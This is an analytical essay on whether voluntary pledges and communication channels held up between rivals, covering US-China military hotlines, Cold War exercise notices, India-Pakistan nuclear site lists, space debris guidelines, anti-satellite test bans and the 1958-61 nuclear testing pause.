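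The collision near Hainan on 1 April 2001 tested whether these talks would help in a crisis. The damaged American plane landed on the island without permission, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew many Chinese officers, but for hours he could not get a senior official to talk to him. Chinese leaders may have needed time to find out what had happened and agree on a position, and lower officials had little reason to speak before them. The two militaries held a special meeting under the 1998 agreement that September.

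In 2008 the American and Chinese defense ministries agreed to set up a direct telephone line. Chinese generals do take American calls when they want to know something. In October 2020, General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. He called again on 8 January 2021, two days after the riot at the US Capitol. Milley later told the Senate that he had wanted to reassure China that no attack was coming. Li took both calls even though relations were bad at the time.

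China's silence in 2001 may have come from confusion, but it has also closed channels to punish the United States. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China canceled talks between regional commanders, the annual defense policy talks and the maritime meetings. On 4 February 2023, soon after the American fighter shot down the balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defense minister, Wei Fenghe, but China refused. Its defense ministry said a few days later that the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

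President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military channels when they met in California in November 2023. Top generals spoke by video that December, the policy talks resumed in January 2024 and the maritime talks in April, and regional commanders spoke in September. The meetings have since become routine again. *China, US militaries maintain working-level contact* (Jiang, 2025) reported that the two militaries held their annual maritime session in Hawaii in November 2025. They held their 19th round of policy talks a month later, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks*.

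### Whether a hotline makes surveillance safer

China has had its own reasons to be wary of crisis channels. Shimodaira explains that it long feared confidence-building measures would legitimize American surveillance near its coast. A related argument is that a hotline makes these missions less risky for the United States, which can then fly more of them. In June 2023, China's new defense minister, Li Shangfu, told a conference in Singapore that the best way to avoid incidents was for ships and planes to stay away from other countries' waters.

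A hotline could leave China worse off, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the United States makes 1,000 surveillance flights a year off China's coast, one in 10,000 ends in a collision, and one collision in ten leads to fighting. The chance of fighting is then about 1% a year. If a hotline halves the chance that a collision leads to fighting, the yearly risk falls to 0.5%. But if the United States feels safer and doubles its flights, the risk returns to 1% and China has twice as many flights off its coast.

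This argument works only if the hotline leads to more flights. China's suspension of talks from August 2022 to November 2023 was a rough test, because the United States should have flown less while the channels were closed. Neither government publishes a full count of flights, but the suspension overlapped with the surge in risky Chinese intercepts, so American planes clearly kept coming. China gave up a way to manage accidents and apparently got no reduction in surveillance in return.

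The argument fits the balloon case even less well, because the craft was Chinese. The United States called it a spy balloon, and China said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course. Refusing Austin's call could hardly discourage American surveillance flights. Beijing more likely refused to show displeasure, which it could do without giving up much.

China's interests may also be changing as its forces travel farther, because it may sometimes need to explain quickly why it is watching other countries from close to their shores. Shimodaira notes that a Chinese intelligence ship crossed Japan's territorial sea in June 2016, the first such passage in 12 years.

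### The memorandum of September 2026

The Watch reported that in November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the American defense chief, and Chinese Defense Minister Dong Jun agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate any problems that arise". The following year Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, told a Chinese military anniversary event that the Pentagon was repairing a broken channel (*DASW Smith Remarks on U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*). Smith wanted communication to last "regardless of broader strategic dynamics", which it had not done in 2022.

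After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the Chinese and U.S. militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called China's one-page summit statement, which also covered the AI incident channel, light on details. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the new military dialogue as an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable.

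The two militaries had apparently not signed the memorandum by 20 November 2026. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels (Newsroom America, *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington*, 2026). Ten days later, a Chinese defense spokesman described that meeting without mentioning a signature (Global Times, *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*, 2026). Церковный (2026), in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*, relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the American administration were slowing the talks. The two sides hoped to finish before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The day after that meeting, Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*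 (2026) listed the year's military contacts but no signed memorandum. The newspaper did report that Xi had called for crisis communication mechanisms among China, the United States and Russia at a meeting with Trump and the Russian leader.

If that account of the delay is right, the obstacle this time was in Washington. Signing the memorandum might not achieve much anyway, because in 2023 the two ministries already had a telephone line and China chose not to use it. The memorandum would be more useful if it named duty officers who must accept a message at any hour, and provided for written messages that arrive even when a minister refuses to talk. It could also include a promise to keep the emergency line out of political disputes. China or the United States could still break that promise, but it would then lose more by refusing a call.

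### Exercise notices after Helsinki

Notices of military exercises also began with a modest promise. In August 1975, 35 states, including the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and almost all of Europe, signed the Helsinki Final Act, a political document rather than a treaty. Under its section on confidence-building, they were to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days in advance and give each exercise's purpose, place, dates and forces. The measure rested, in the Final Act's words, "upon a voluntary basis". Western governments had reason to want such notices because Warsaw Pact exercises had helped prepare the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia.

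States generally announced the exercises that the Final Act covered. NATO and neutral countries also announced many smaller ones and often invited observers. The Soviet Union and its allies usually disclosed as little as the Final Act allowed. In September 1981, while the independent trade union Solidarity held its first congress in Poland, about 100,000 Soviet troops took part in the exercise Zapad-81 nearby. Moscow gave advance notice but left out required details, including the number of troops. President Ronald Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that this omission had broken a political commitment but Soviet notices had improved in 1983.

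The Soviet Union therefore gave less information when its neighbors most needed it, but it still sent a notice, which is modest evidence of a norm. The promise was weaker as a warning system, because an exercise could frighten a rival without involving many troops. In November 1983, NATO practiced the release of nuclear weapons in a command exercise called Able Archer. The exercise mainly involved headquarters and communications, so it didn't meet the Helsinki threshold for notice. Some Soviet forces went on alert, though historians disagree about how seriously Moscow feared an attack.

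The same 35 states agreed on much stricter rules in Stockholm in September 1986. These rules included inspections, so they went beyond a minimal declaration, though they were still not a treaty.

| Term | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Land exercises that require notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Normal warning time | 21 days | 42 days |
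| Area covered in the Soviet Union | A 250 km strip along its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| Observers | At the host's discretion | Required for exercises of 17,000 troops or more |
| Inspection | None | On site, with no right of refusal |

### From voluntary notices to inspections

Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in Moscow in March 1985, between the two agreements, so we can't conclude from their order alone that the voluntary promise led to the inspected one.

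By then the voluntary notices had been in effect for nearly ten years, and the Soviet Union still did not accept inspections. When the Stockholm talks opened in January 1984, Soviet negotiators preferred broad pledges, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and treated on-site inspection as spying. Gorbachev changed this position, and in August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, went to Stockholm to announce that Moscow would accept inspections. The conference reached agreement the following month, and a year later American officers inspected an exercise near Minsk.

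Gorbachev also accepted on-site inspections in the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, though no voluntary notices had covered those missiles. The change of leadership, unlike the years of notices, was therefore probably enough to explain the inspections.

However, some of the progress came before Gorbachev. In September 1983, days after a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner, the 35 states agreed at the Madrid meeting, a follow-up to Helsinki, that the next set of measures should be verifiable and apply as far east as the Urals. By 1985 the negotiators had a forum and had spent a decade disputing what a proper notice should contain. Helsinki helped determine what the Stockholm rules covered and gave Gorbachev a place to agree to them quickly. Without Helsinki, the same change of leadership might have led to inspections of something else, or to inspections of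 exercises that began a few years later.

The stricter rules didn't work any better when tension was high. By 2022 the Stockholm rules had developed into the Vienna Document, which lets states ask each other about unusual military activity. That February, Ukraine asked Russia to explain its forces near the Ukrainian border. Russia, which was about to invade and had nothing to gain from an honest reply, didn't answer.

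### India and Pakistan's January lists

India and Pakistan agreed in December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Every 1 January, they exchange lists of the latitude and longitude of their reactors, enrichment plants and other sites. The agreement is legally binding, so it isn't strictly a minimal declaration, but it doesn't provide for inspections or penalties.

The two governments have exchanged the lists every year since 1992. They did so in January 2002, when hundreds of thousands of their troops faced each other after an attack on the Indian parliament, and in January 2009, weeks after gunmen from Pakistan killed more than 160 people in Mumbai. They did it again in January 2026, less than eight months after four days of missile and drone strikes on each other.

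The effect of the lists is less clear. They are secret, so outsiders can't check them, and each country reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. India and Pakistan probably already knew about most of the listed sites, but the lists also state which sites each owner considers protected. Neither country has attacked a listed site, but both had strong reasons not to, because an attack on a reactor could spread radiation across the region and invite retaliation against the attacker's own reactors. Much of this record could therefore be explained by selection, meaning that the two countries promised something they would have done anyway.

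The two armies also have a hotline between their directors of military operations, but its record is more uneven. On 10 May 2025, the Pakistani director called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop fighting that afternoon. But when India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022, it didn't use the hotline to warn Pakistan immediately, and it publicly acknowledged the accident only two days later. A government may be most embarrassed to use a hotline after an accident, even though accidents are the clearest reason to have one.

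### What each side loses by stopping

Routine notices probably survive hostility best because the side that stops sending them also hurts itself. If India withheld its list, it would weaken the protection of its own reactors and might appear to be planning to attack Pakistan's. If a country launches a test missile without warning, a nuclear rival might mistake it for an attack. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in February 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of long-range missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

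Notices are also easy for a hostile government to continue. An official can send one without a meeting, a joint photograph or friendly words. Because the date is fixed, nobody has to decide during a crisis whether the other side deserves to receive it.

Regular meetings need a host, visas and a willingness to be seen together, so canceling them is an obvious way to protest. The American-Soviet naval review continued after the invasion of Afghanistan because both navies valued it. China seems to have thought that the United States needed their maritime talks more than China did, so China would lose little by canceling them in 2022.

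Whether an emergency call goes through depends most on the politics of the moment. In 1967 and in May 2025, both sides wanted to limit or stop the fighting, and the calls went through. When China refused a call in 2023, it wanted to show anger and there was no fighting to stop, so the refusal doesn't prove that Beijing would ignore a call after a collision between warships. The delay in 2001 is more worrying because it followed a real accident that left one pilot dead and 24 Americans in Chinese hands.

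Governments may keep sending notices partly because the notices reveal little. India and Pakistan exchange coordinates that their satellites could mostly find, and the Soviet Union kept sending exercise notices but left out troop numbers when those numbers mattered. A channel that regularly carried more sensitive information would be more useful in a crisis, but a government would have more reason to close it.

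## Did the space debris guidelines change satellite disposal and anti-satellite tests?

Space agencies agreed on voluntary guidelines against space debris in 2002, and the United Nations endorsed a shorter version in 2007. The guidelines probably helped to clear dead satellites and rocket stages from busy orbits, mainly because governments copied them into the licenses that companies need. They probably had less effect on small satellites in low orbit, most of which fall back to Earth by themselves. They did not stop governments from shooting at satellites. The United States, Russia, China and India all had agencies in the group that wrote the 2002 text, and each has since destroyed a satellite with a missile.

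### Why debris endangers the country that makes it

Space debris is any human-made object in orbit that no longer works, from a whole satellite to a chip of metal. Objects in low orbit travel at more than 7 kilometers a second, so a fist-sized fragment can destroy a satellite. When a satellite breaks up, the fragments soon spread along its orbit and later form a shell around the Earth. The country that caused the break-up can't steer the fragments away from its own spacecraft. The International Space Station had seven people on board, two of them Russian, when Russia destroyed an old satellite in November 2021. Payload's *Australia Bans Direct-Ascent ASAT Testing* recounts that the crew had to take shelter.

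How long the danger lasts depends mostly on altitude, because traces of air slow objects until they fall into the atmosphere. This can take days, months or decades, according to OECD's *Managing vulnerabilities, dependencies and sustainability risks of the space economy*. At 250 kilometers most fragments fall within weeks or months, but at 850 kilometers many stay up for decades, during which they can hit other objects and create more fragments. In its annual report on the space environment, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) expects such collisions to increase the debris in low orbit even if nothing is ever launched again.

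Every operator benefits from clean orbits, but the operator of a dying satellite pays to remove it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that removal costs $2 million in fuel and lost service and prevents $10 million in expected damage across all operators. An operator that owns a tenth of the satellites at risk avoids only $1 million in damage to its own satellites, so it does better to leave the dead satellite where it is. An operator that owns a third avoids about $3.3 million and does better to remove it. Small operators therefore face something like the prisoner's dilemma, while a company with thousands of satellites at one altitude has reason to clean up even if nobody else does.

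### What the agencies and the UN recommended

The Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC) is a forum where national space agencies share research on debris. Its members agreed by consensus on the *Space debris mitigation guidelines* (2002). The guidelines recommended that spacecraft not shed parts during normal use and that operators limit the risk of collisions. They also recommended that operators empty fuel tanks and discharge batteries at the end of a mission, because leftover energy can make a dead spacecraft explode.

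The agencies also wanted operators to clear two regions after use. The first is low Earth orbit, up to 2,000 kilometers, where they called 25 years after the end of a mission "a reasonable and appropriate lifetime limit". The second surrounds the geostationary orbit at 35,786 kilometers, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and stays above the same place. No air reaches that high, so the operator has to push a dead satellite farther out, by at least

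235 km + 1,000 × C × A/m.

Here C measures how strongly sunlight pushes the satellite, and A/m is its area in square meters divided by its mass in kilograms. With typical values of 1.5 for C and 0.02 for A/m, the satellite has to rise by 265 kilometers. Anyone with good tracking data can check whether it did.

The agencies were less strict about deliberate destruction. They said nobody should plan or carry out destruction that creates long-lived debris, but they allowed intentional break-ups at altitudes low enough for the fragments to fall out of orbit quickly.

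COPUOS, the UN's space committee, wanted general guidelines that more states would accept, so it left out the 25-year figure. It asked operators only to avoid leaving dead objects in low orbit for the long term. It kept the exception for destruction at low altitude "when intentional break-ups are necessary", but did not say who decides what is necessary. According to UNOOSA, the UN office for space affairs, the committee expected the guidelines to "decrease the likelihood of friction and conflict".

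Compliance with both texts could largely reflect a selection effect, since they recommended some practices that were already in use. The agencies wrote that their guidelines "describe existing practices", and they drew on an American standard from 1995, a Japanese one from 1996 and a Russian one from 2000. By 2007, according to COPUOS, designers had already reduced the number of lens covers and other parts that spacecraft released. Operators would have followed these recommendations fairly well even if nobody had written them down.

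### Satellites that fall by themselves

ESA uses tracking data to estimate whether each dead satellite will leave low orbit within 25 years. It also distinguishes satellites whose operators acted to bring them down from those that fall on their own. The table covers satellites whose missions ended from 2020 to 2024, excluding those used for human spaceflight.

| Mass | Met the limit with no action | Already met it, but the operator acted anyway | Steered into the atmosphere | Moved out of an orbit that broke the limit | Missed the limit |
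|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 99.0% | 0.1% | – | – | 0.9% |
| 10–100 kg | 86.9% | 0.4% | – | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 100–1,000 kg | 40.0% | 51.0% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 37% | 4% | 9% | 6% | 43% |

The smallest satellites have an almost perfect compliance record, but nearly all of them complied without any action by their operators. The best test of the guidelines is what operators did with satellites whose working orbits broke the limit. Of all satellites weighing 100 to 1,000 kilograms, 8.7% worked in such orbits, and only 0.7% were moved to a suitable one. Even if every satellite that operators steered into the atmosphere also came from a long-lived orbit, the success rate is 1.0 out of 9.0, or 11%. For satellites over 1,000 kilograms, the same generous assumption gives 15 out of 58, or 26%.

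ESA's summary gives a much higher figure of about 85% for satellites successfully removed from orbits that broke the limit, in the best years of the last decade. But the charts behind this figure leave out only satellites that met the limit without any action, so they seem to count as successes the many satellites that operators brought down from orbits that already met the limit. Most of these belong to large constellations (groups of satellites that work as one system).

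Choosing a low orbit is also a way to comply. Josses and Sanchez Ortiz (2026), in *Zero Debris Introduction*, noted that the most popular orbits now fall below the 25-year limit "by selection". But operators have other reasons to fly low, such as sharper pictures and shorter signal delays. Bringing satellites down early from these orbits does reduce the risk of collisions, since a dead satellite at 550 kilometers can stay up for several years, but the 25-year rule didn't require it.

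Rocket stages are better evidence of effort, because an operator has to save fuel and restart the engine to steer a stage into the ocean. According to ESA, the share of stages that came down under control rose from 10% to over 65% in a decade. ESA links part of this increase to launches of large constellations, so a few companies may account for much of it.

Natural decay can't explain any of the compliance in geostationary orbit. Operators tried to move between 85% and 100% of the satellites that retired there in the last decade out of the orbit, depending on the year, and between 70% and 90% rose far enough to comply. Self-interest probably helped, because companies use the same few positions for decades and a dead satellite drifting along the orbit endangers its owner's next one.

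The effect of the advice on fuel tanks and batteries is harder to judge. Unintended break-ups averaged 9.3 a year over the whole space age and 9.8 a year over the last two decades, so the guidelines don't appear to have reduced their number. But far more objects are in orbit now, so the risk for each has probably fallen. Break-ups in which at least half the fragments stay in orbit for more than ten years also became rarer, at 1.5 a year compared with a long-run average of 2.3.

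ESA still considers compliance too low. If current launch traffic and disposal habits continue, it expects the long-term risk in low orbit to reach four times its first target for sustainability.

### From voluntary text to license

A company has to take a guideline seriously if its launch license includes it. Governments have a reason to include it because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes them responsible for what their companies do in space. France made the 25-year limit compulsory in technical rules of 2011, and UNOOSA's *Space Debris Compendium* (2025) has entries on the practice of countries from Tunisia to the United States. Under the proposed EU Space Act, launch companies would have to submit plans for debris control and disposal when they apply for authorization, according to the law firm Heuking (2026).

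In the United States, most of the pressure on companies comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial satellites because they use radio. The FCC has required plans for limiting debris since 2004. In September 2022 it cut the time a satellite may stay in low orbit after its mission from 25 years to five, starting with satellites launched in September 2024. The new limit also covers foreign satellites that serve American customers, although Advanced Television's *ESA: Satellite operators are breaking de-orbit rules* describes it as one for networks with American licenses. ESA adopted a five-year limit in 2023, but only for its own projects. Such a limit would be difficult to meet for heavy satellites, since 59% of those over 1,000 kilograms that retired between 2020 and 2024 will stay in orbit for more than five years.

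The FCC can also punish a company that fails to carry out its plan. In 2023 the broadcaster DISH agreed to pay $150,000 because one of its geostationary satellites ran low on fuel and rose only about 120 kilometers instead of the 300 DISH had promised. That is a small sum for a large company, but a regulator can also delay or refuse the next license, which would cost an operator much more.

The voluntary text contributed to these rules by giving regulators in many countries the same 25-year figure to copy. The agencies wrote in 2002 that several national guidelines had already settled on that figure. The text made it an international recommendation, which governments without a rule of their own could then adopt.

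The effect of licensing is difficult to separate from that of commercial interest. In 2018 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to fly the first group of its Starlink satellites at about 550 kilometers instead of 1,150. It argued that dead satellites would fall out of orbit sooner and that customers would have shorter signal delays. The company needed the regulator's approval, but it also wanted a faster network and to protect the thousands of satellites it planned to launch.

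The timing suggests that commercial interest mattered more, at least for satellites in low orbit. Kratos' *Payloads Clearance in Low Earth Orbit* credits large constellations with changing the disposal figures. Those constellations arrived about 17 years after the agencies' guidelines but before the FCC's five-year limit, so that limit can't have caused the early improvement. Older licenses with a 25-year limit may have helped, but they didn't require companies to remove satellites within months, as some constellation operators do.

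### Four satellites destroyed by missiles

Commercial licenses don't apply to a defense ministry that wants to test a weapon. Such tests began long before the guidelines. In 1983 the Soviet Union announced it would stop launching anti-satellite weapons as long as other countries did the same. The United States destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 1985, at an altitude of about 350 miles (560 kilometers). Congress then barred further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union kept to its moratorium. CFR's *China's Anti-Satellite Test* says Washington ended testing because debris could harm commercial and military satellites. No country shot down another satellite for more than twenty years. This restraint began before the 2002 guidelines and the UN text, so neither can explain it.

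China ended the pause in anti-satellite tests on 11 January 2007 by destroying a satellite. Its space agency had agreed to the 2002 guidelines, though the UN text was first adopted in committee about a month after the test. Three other countries have destroyed satellites since then, including the United States, which had done so once before.

| Test | Altitude | Trackable fragments | How the government justified it |
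|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | About 865 km | About 3,500 | It wasn't aimed at any country and threatened nobody |
| United States, February 2008 | About 250 km | About 170 | The satellite was falling to Earth with toxic fuel on board |
| India, March 2019 | About 280 km | About 130 | India needed to defend its satellites, and the fragments would fall within weeks |
| Russia, November 2021 | 465–490 km | At least 1,500 | It was a defense test, and the fragments endangered no spacecraft |

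Most of the debris still in orbit from anti-satellite tests comes from China's 2007 test. In *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* (2025), the Secure World Foundation, an American group that promotes the sustainable use of space, reported that more than 2,500 fragments from that test were still in orbit 18 years later. The foundation's *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2025) counted 2,920 remaining fragments from all American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests, so the 2007 test accounted for more than 85% of them.

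Arms Control Wonk's *Chinese ASAT Likely Made Massive Debris* (2007) quotes an American government spokesman as saying that China's development and testing of anti-satellite weapons went against "the spirit of cooperation" in civil space. The quoted statement does not accuse China of breaking the guidelines. In 2021, by contrast, American officials made the debris a main part of their complaint about Russia.

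### China's later tests and India's low altitude

China kept testing the same kind of missile but stopped destroying satellites. Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) lists more than a dozen tests since 2005, and only the 2007 test left long-lived debris. In January 2010 the missile hit a ballistic target at an altitude of about 250 kilometers. The fragments fell back to Earth because the target was not in orbit. China described this test and several later ones as missile defense tests.

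Brian Weeden, a space security analyst, argued in The Space Review's *Through a glass, darkly* that international criticism after China's 2007 test, and the American shootdown of a satellite in 2008, "arguably resulted in a change in Chinese behavior". The change is consistent with a norm against long-lived debris, but also with simpler explanations. China had already shown that it could hit a satellite, it was launching more satellites of its own, and it could improve the missile by firing at other targets. Its tests in 2005 and 2006 hadn't left debris, so the 2007 test may have been an exception in a program that seldom needed to destroy anything.

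The title of a Federation of American Scientists paper, *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*, suggests that China may also have given up little by stopping destructive tests. If such a test adds little to a missile program and endangers the tester's own satellites, a government has good reason to avoid it regardless of the guidelines.

India's test followed the guidelines more closely, since it fit almost exactly the exception for break-ups at low altitude. The Indian government cited the altitude in its defense, but it was too optimistic about the fragments. The low altitude reduced the danger, but some fragments stayed in orbit for more than a year, and the collision threw some into orbits above the International Space Station, although the target had been well below it.

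India also had self-interested reasons to choose a low target. It operates valuable observation satellites several hundred kilometers higher, and it had seen how other countries reacted to China's 2007 test. A low target is easier to reach, so India gave up little by choosing one. The altitude therefore can't show whether Indian officials felt bound by the guidelines. Their explanation is better evidence, because it shows they expected other governments to judge the test by its debris.

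Russia's test in 2021 is the strongest evidence against a norm. Russia destroyed a satellite that weighed more than two tons and orbited about 200 kilometers higher than India's target, while its own cosmonauts were in orbit nearby. It then denied that the fragments were dangerous. The denial is at most weak evidence of a norm, because it was false and Russia didn't promise to act differently.

In 2009, Michael Listner, a space lawyer, proposed that Washington, Moscow and Beijing sign a version of the 1972 naval agreement for space. He abandoned the idea in The Space Review's *Reconsidering the efficacy of an "Incidents in Outer Space Agreement"*, written after the Russian test. He argued that states would claim to support norms that diplomats had agreed on without following them, while habits that grew out of experience might slowly become law. The habit of testing against low or ballistic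 targets may be an early example. However, it also lets every government keep developing anti-satellite weapons, and Weeden warned that silence about debris-free tests could make such tests seem responsible.

### The American pledge of April 2022

On 18 April 2022, five months after the Russian test, the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight at their targets without first going into orbit. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) reported that the United States also wanted to establish "a new international norm for responsible behavior in space". The pledge is a moratorium, so the United States can withdraw it at any time.

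The United States gave up little by making the promise. Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out that the United States relies heavily on satellites and so has an unusually large interest in limiting debris. The country had also not announced any plans since the Cold War to field a dedicated anti-satellite missile. The promise still allows tests against simulated targets, and the navy had shown in 2008 that it could adapt a missile defense interceptor to hit a satellite.

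In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment. Its resolution, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), describes this as an "urgent, initial measure" and leaves room for a binding agreement later. The vote was 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions. According to *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*, China and Russia voted against and India abstained, so the United States was the only supporter that had itself destroyed a satellite.

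Canada was the first to follow the American example. Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022) counted nine countries by the end of that year, including Japan, Britain, South Korea and France. European Spaceflight's *EU Member States Commit to Not Test Direct-Ascent ASAT Systems* reported that all 27 members of the European Union later made the commitment together. By 2025 the Secure World Foundation had counted 37 countries besides the United States.

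Most of the 37 countries that pledged not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests wouldn't have conducted one anyway. Austria said it had "never developed any capacities" for such a test, in a statement quoted in *Three More Countries Join Pledge Against Destructive ASAT Tests*. But Japan gave up an option it might have had, because its destroyers carry the same family of interceptors that the United States used to shoot down a satellite in 2008. Wide membership can also make a test more embarrassing for a country that hasn't joined.

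No country is known to have carried out a destructive missile test against a satellite between the pledge and early 2026. ESA's figures imply only two deliberate break-ups from 2016 to 2025, which matches the Indian and Russian tests. But there were only four such tests in the 15 years from 2007 to 2021, or about 0.27 a year. If they happened at random at that rate, the chance of none in the four years from 2022 to 2025 would be e^(−0.27 × 4), or about 34%. The lack of tests is therefore weak evidence that the pledge worked, especially as Russia, China and India never joined it.

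### A ban on the test or on the weapon

Russia and China object that the pledge bans tests but not the weapon itself. The United States already has interceptors that can reach satellites in low orbit, so it can stop destructive tests and keep the capability. A country that has never tested would find it harder to trust a new weapon. Russia and China prefer a treaty that bans placing weapons in space and using force there. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* explains that the United States opposed their draft treaty for years without offering an alternative, before it began to propose rules about behavior.

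Carnegie's reading of the pledge's wording confirms that the objection is correct about the pledge. The objection is less convincing as a defense of the draft Russian and Chinese treaty, which would ban weapons in orbit but let countries build and test ground-based missiles, including the ones China and Russia have used against satellites. Each side has proposed limits that mainly affect weapons the other side might want.

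A ban on destructive tests is also easier to verify than a ban on the weapon. Radars in many countries can detect the fragments of a satellite, so a government that breaks the promise is almost certain to be caught. But a missile that can hit a satellite looks much like one that can hit a warhead. Weeden suggested that the United States might not want a norm against the technology, because its own missile defenses depend on it.

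Weapons programs have continued on all sides since 2022. China announced further missile interception tests in June 2022 and April 2023, and Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) examines reports that China may have a new anti-satellite interceptor. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) reports that the United States has awarded at least one contract for prototype space-based interceptors. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants "total orbital supremacy" over China and Russia. France, Germany, India and Japan are interested in satellites that could guard their own spacecraft and might also threaten others.

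Many of these programs began before 2022, and governments have military reasons to prefer them, so the pledge may not be why governments are developing weapons it doesn't cover. A jammer can block a satellite's signals for an hour without leaving fragments or starting a war. Samson and Brett found that countries at war, including Russia, which rejected the pledge, have used only non-destructive methods against space systems.

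The American pledge also doesn't cover the most dangerous weapon in this field, a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing one, which Russia denied. A nuclear explosion in low orbit could disable satellites over a wide area, including Russian and Chinese ones. That April, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against an arms race in space, and China abstained (UN Geneva, *General Assembly debates Russia's veto of space arms race resolution*, 2024). In December the General Assembly voted 167 to 4 to reaffirm the 1967 Outer Space Treaty's ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit (Kuramitsu, *UN Reaffirms Outer Space Treaty*, 2024). The treaty is legally binding, but it bans putting such weapons in orbit and doesn't ban developing them, which is the same gap that Russia and China criticize in the American pledge.

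## Have nuclear rivals given up tests or weapons on a pledge alone?

In 1991 and 1992 the American, Soviet and Russian presidents promised to withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and they largely did so without a treaty or inspections. Their armed forces no longer wanted most of these weapons. Pledges not to test have a more mixed record. A pause that began in 1958 ended with 45 Soviet explosions in 65 days, but the pauses of the 1990s have mostly held for about thirty years. A 1994 pledge by the United States and Russia to stop aiming missiles at each other changed almost nothing.

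### Parallel statements in 1958

The first pause in nuclear testing had no jointly agreed text. The Soviet Union announced on 31 March 1958 that it was stopping its tests. This promise required little of the Soviet Union at the time. President Dwight Eisenhower objected in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958) that Moscow had just finished an unusually intense series of tests and reserved the right to resume if the United States carried out the tests it had already announced.

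That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to study how to detect tests. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year from the start of test ban talks on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. His *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) made any extension depend on a working inspection system and progress in other arms control.

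According to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted the date for the talks but not a pause in testing. All three nuclear powers of the time, including Britain, hurried through more tests before the talks began, and the Soviet Union continued testing until 3 November. Eisenhower responded in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the United States was no longer bound by its offer but would keep the pause for the time being.

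The American pledge became even weaker a year later. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), Eisenhower said the United States was free to test again and promised only to announce any test first. The Soviet government had said that August that it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did. Neither country tested for almost 34 months in all, much longer than the American pledge not to test had lasted.

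### Preparations and the Soviet series of 1961

Weapons laboratories kept working throughout the pause, as Eisenhower had said they would. Los Alamos also secretly ran about 35 experiments in which a little nuclear material underwent fission, releasing less energy than a pound of TNT. American officials decided these were not weapons tests. Governments still disagree about how small an explosion a test ban should cover.

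The United States was less ready to test on a large scale because it had dismantled most of its test facilities in Nevada and the Pacific. Pressure to rebuild them grew in 1961. Ogle describes military chiefs who wanted to resume atmospheric tests, officials debating when to announce preparations, and a July Gallup poll in which supporters of American tests outnumbered opponents by more than two to one. The United States might have ended the pause itself if the Soviet Union had not done so first.

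Khrushchev told a meeting at the Kremlin in July that the pause would end. Only the physicist Andrei Sakharov openly objected, according to AIP's *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. In the Cold War International History Project's *CWIHP Bulletin 4* (1994), the bomb designers Viktor Adamsky and Yuri Smirnov recalled that they began preparing new tests about six weeks before the public announcement, which would be mid-July. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961) dates Khrushchev's meeting with McCloy, President John F. Kennedy's disarmament adviser, to 26 July. According to Ogle, Khrushchev told McCloy that his scientists were pressing him to test but that he had so far put off the decision. If the designers' dates are right, their preparations had already begun.

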